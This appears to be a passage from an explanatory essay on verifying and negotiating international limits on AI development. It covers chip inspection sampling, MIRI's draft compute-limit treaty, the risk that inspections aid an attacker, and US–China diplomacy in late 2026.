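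Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, a state that slipped 1,000 altered devices into production would have a 63 percent chance of being caught, just short of the two-thirds required in the first example. With 10,000 altered devices, discovery would be almost certain. Sampling therefore works well against a state that needs many chips to train a forbidden model, but poorly against one that wants to copy a finished model out of the system, because a single altered device might be enough.

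Each government would have to trust the design as well as the factory. Some people have suspected America's National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and China would worry about similar sabotage in a chip. One solution is to give each device two guarantee processors, one from each side, and have it lock if their outputs differ. *Demonstrating Restraint* says this technology may take several years to develop.

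### MIRI's draft agreement

Human inspectors could start work before such chips exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would limit how many arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model.

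| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

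To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and place inspectors where the chips are used. Only monitored sites could hold more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the upper limit, but only about two weeks to reach the lower one.

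Secret projects would therefore have to be small or slow. A state that broke out openly with 100,000 such chips could pass the upper limit in less than six hours. Scher and colleagues recognize that leaving the chips in place makes breakout faster. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. But dismantling them would also deprive people of the AI they already use, so the draft relies on inspectors and a quick response instead. The United States has far more computing power than China and could break out much faster, so China would need stronger assurances even though both countries would be under the same limit.

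Better methods would also weaken a fixed limit. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations five years from now would achieve what takes more than 2 × 10²⁶ today. Progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

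Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, informers and spies. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. But a small group could develop an idea without running it on a monitored chip, so the research ban would be the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Without it, the limits on chips would lose their value within a few years.

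The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets, but argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction makes these losses acceptable. A government that thinks the chance is much lower, or that fears its rival more than it fears AI, would not agree.

### When inspection helps an attacker

An inspector with free access to a rival's data centers learns whether the rival is cheating, but also learns things that would help in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this side effect is the main obstacle to limiting arms. In their model, one state may secretly build weapons, and the other can respond by attacking or by arming itself. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but more openness also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war. Past some point, that state would rather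 use what it has learned than keep the deal.

To continue the earlier example, suppose *m* must be at least 67 percent to stop the inspected state from cheating. The inspecting state gets 25 from keeping the deal, and it gets more from attacking when its inspectors can see more.

| What inspectors learn that would help in an attack | Value of attacking | The inspecting state keeps the deal if *m* is no higher than | Result |
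|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | Deal possible with *m* from 67% to 100% |
| A little | 30 × *m* | 83% | Deal possible with *m* from 67% to 83% |
| A great deal | 50 × *m* | 50% | No deal |

As the first row shows, the two states can always make a deal if inspection reveals nothing of military use, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, a state that started building weapons would face the same response as without a deal, so neither side risks anything by signing and both save the expense of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

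Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies were used to Iraqi concealment and took the lack of evidence as a sign of more concealment, which led to the war of 2003.

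Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on German arms without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

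AI may be an especially hard case for arms control. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. The idea comes from their earlier paper, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. To judge what an AI model is for, inspectors might need its algorithms, training data and planned uses, all of which would help a rival compete or attack.

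One reply is that the problem depends on what an agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning it into bombs could require searches of many military bases. By the same reasoning, counting chips and measuring the size of training runs should be much safer for the inspected state than examining its research. MIRI's limits on computing power are therefore safer to verify than its research ban. Guarantee processors could help verify the computing limits by reporting only whether a run had stayed within them, but they could not detect research ideas that nobody had yet tried in a run.

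How much inspectors would help an attacker also depends on the kind of attack. They would add little to a missile attack, because satellites can already find large data centers. They might help sabotage a great deal by learning which software a laboratory runs, who has access to it and how the laboratory stores its models. In the earlier examples, sabotage is also the attack the trailing state would be most willing to make. Inspectors from a third country could reduce this danger if both governments trusted them not to pass on what they saw.

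Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of controls on AI as a whole. The cartel would make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by requiring it to carry a digital watermark or run on special hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, just as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

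In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe specify when cheating would be unattractive enough for this to work. A state must not be able to keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it, and the first state with AGI must not be able to eliminate its rivals. In terms of the breakout test, this means *G* has to be small. The cartel could therefore make ordinary competition in military AI safer, but it offers little to a trailing state that expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage.

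### Keeping the lead and promising not to use it

A leader unwilling to accept limits could try to convince its rival that it will never use its advantage to threaten the rival's survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest call this "restraint" and examine how the United States might make it believable. In terms of the attack condition, the leader's aim is to lower *u* without giving up its lead.

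The model adapts a game that Fearon devised to study threats. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. A restrained leader gains nothing by dominating its rival. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. In the numerical example below, an aggressive leader gains 40 from domination, and either kind of leader loses 30 if attacked.

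A leader might try to show good faith by giving something up in advance. A restrained leader would give up as much as 30 to avoid an attack, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 70, because avoiding the attack would also let it dominate its rival. The rival therefore learns nothing from any sacrifice a restrained leader would be willing to make. The same is true of a sacrifice the leader makes later whether or not it keeps its promise.

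A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, but it must be at least as large as the gain from domination. A penalty of 10 would still leave an aggressive leader 30 better off for breaking the promise. Public promises carry some penalty, since voters and foreign governments may punish those who break them. But American voters might not mind if their president broke a promise to a rival and the country benefited, and a dominant state would have little to fear from foreign governments. The advantage that makes a promise necessary also makes the usual penalties seem trivial, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem".

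Their "type shift problem" is that a restrained government may turn aggressive or lose an election to one that is. The rival waits only if the chance of this happening by the time the leader has its advantage is no greater than the cost of attacking divided by the loss from domination. With the earlier values of 20 and 100, the limit is 20 percent. Attacks always work in their game, but if they worked only 60 percent of the time, the limit would rise to 33 percent. If each new administration has a 15 percent chance of abandoning restraint, the chance that at least one does so is 28 percent over two changes of government and 39 percent over three. Under the 33 percent limit, the rival would trust the promise for two changes but not for three.

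Patell and Guest suggest several steps that the United States could take soon. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials known for restraint. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and close the loopholes that let presidents delay telling Congress about covert operations. Patell and Guest consider each step weak by itself, and some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were almost ready.

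They also describe stronger measures that would need new technology or a great change in politics:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The chips would have to be worth more than domination, and an American government powerful enough to dominate China might also be able to take them back.
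- "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Their owner would have a reason to build ones it could fool. A missile that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace has a simpler question to answer and would be harder to deceive.
- Automatic penalties could cut the power to military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar feature, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm could disarm the United States when it had done nothing wrong.

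The most complete guarantee would be AI that could not or would not help to dominate other countries, an idea close to the rule Delaney suggested. A rival that was sure of this would have no reason to attack. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and an AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the rule. The rival would also need proof that the United States had no other advanced AI hidden, which could mean tracking most of the country's computing power. A leader offering this guarantee would therefore have to accept much the same inspections as under an agreement to limit AI.

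Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the trailing state has doubts. In the worked example, that state attacks if it puts *u* above one-third, where *u* is the product of three probabilities: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the leader will get it, and that the leader will use it to dominate.

| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the leader gets it | The rival waits if the chance of the leader using it is below |
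|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | Any level |

In the first row, the leader has to persuade a frightened rival that it would probably behave well with unlimited power. In the second row, an even chance of good behavior is enough. A promise might only need to last until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself. Restraint is therefore most useful early in the race. If the leader makes rapid progress, the rival's doubts about the first two chances will fade, and the rival will have to rely much more on the leader's word.

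### Diplomacy in late 2026

Dario Amodei's proposals to slow AI development combine restraint at home with an effort to keep China behind. In a September essay, he argued that the AI industry must slow itself down. He also wanted the US government to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, and to act against smuggling and China's use of data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay.

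In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei opposes a general pause but wants outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He suggests that a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the United States leads by only about 93 days, as the comparison of public models suggests, a single wait could use up most of its lead unless China slowed down too. This helps explain why he wants to restrict China's supply of chips. But a wider gap in computing power would also let the United States pull ahead faster if it broke a later agreement, so China would have less reason to trust one.

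His plan has little support so far in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Even if adopted, the plan would bind only American laboratories, and China could not count on a later administration to keep it.

Trump met Xi Jinping in September. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the dispute over export controls at home, where Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi. The two governments also plan talks on AI, which MacCarthy and Schonander want to confine to shared technical risks. Such talks would leave both countries free to race, but they could be the first stage of an agreement like MIRI's, in which Scher and colleagues would start with confidence-building and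 openness and add limits on training later.
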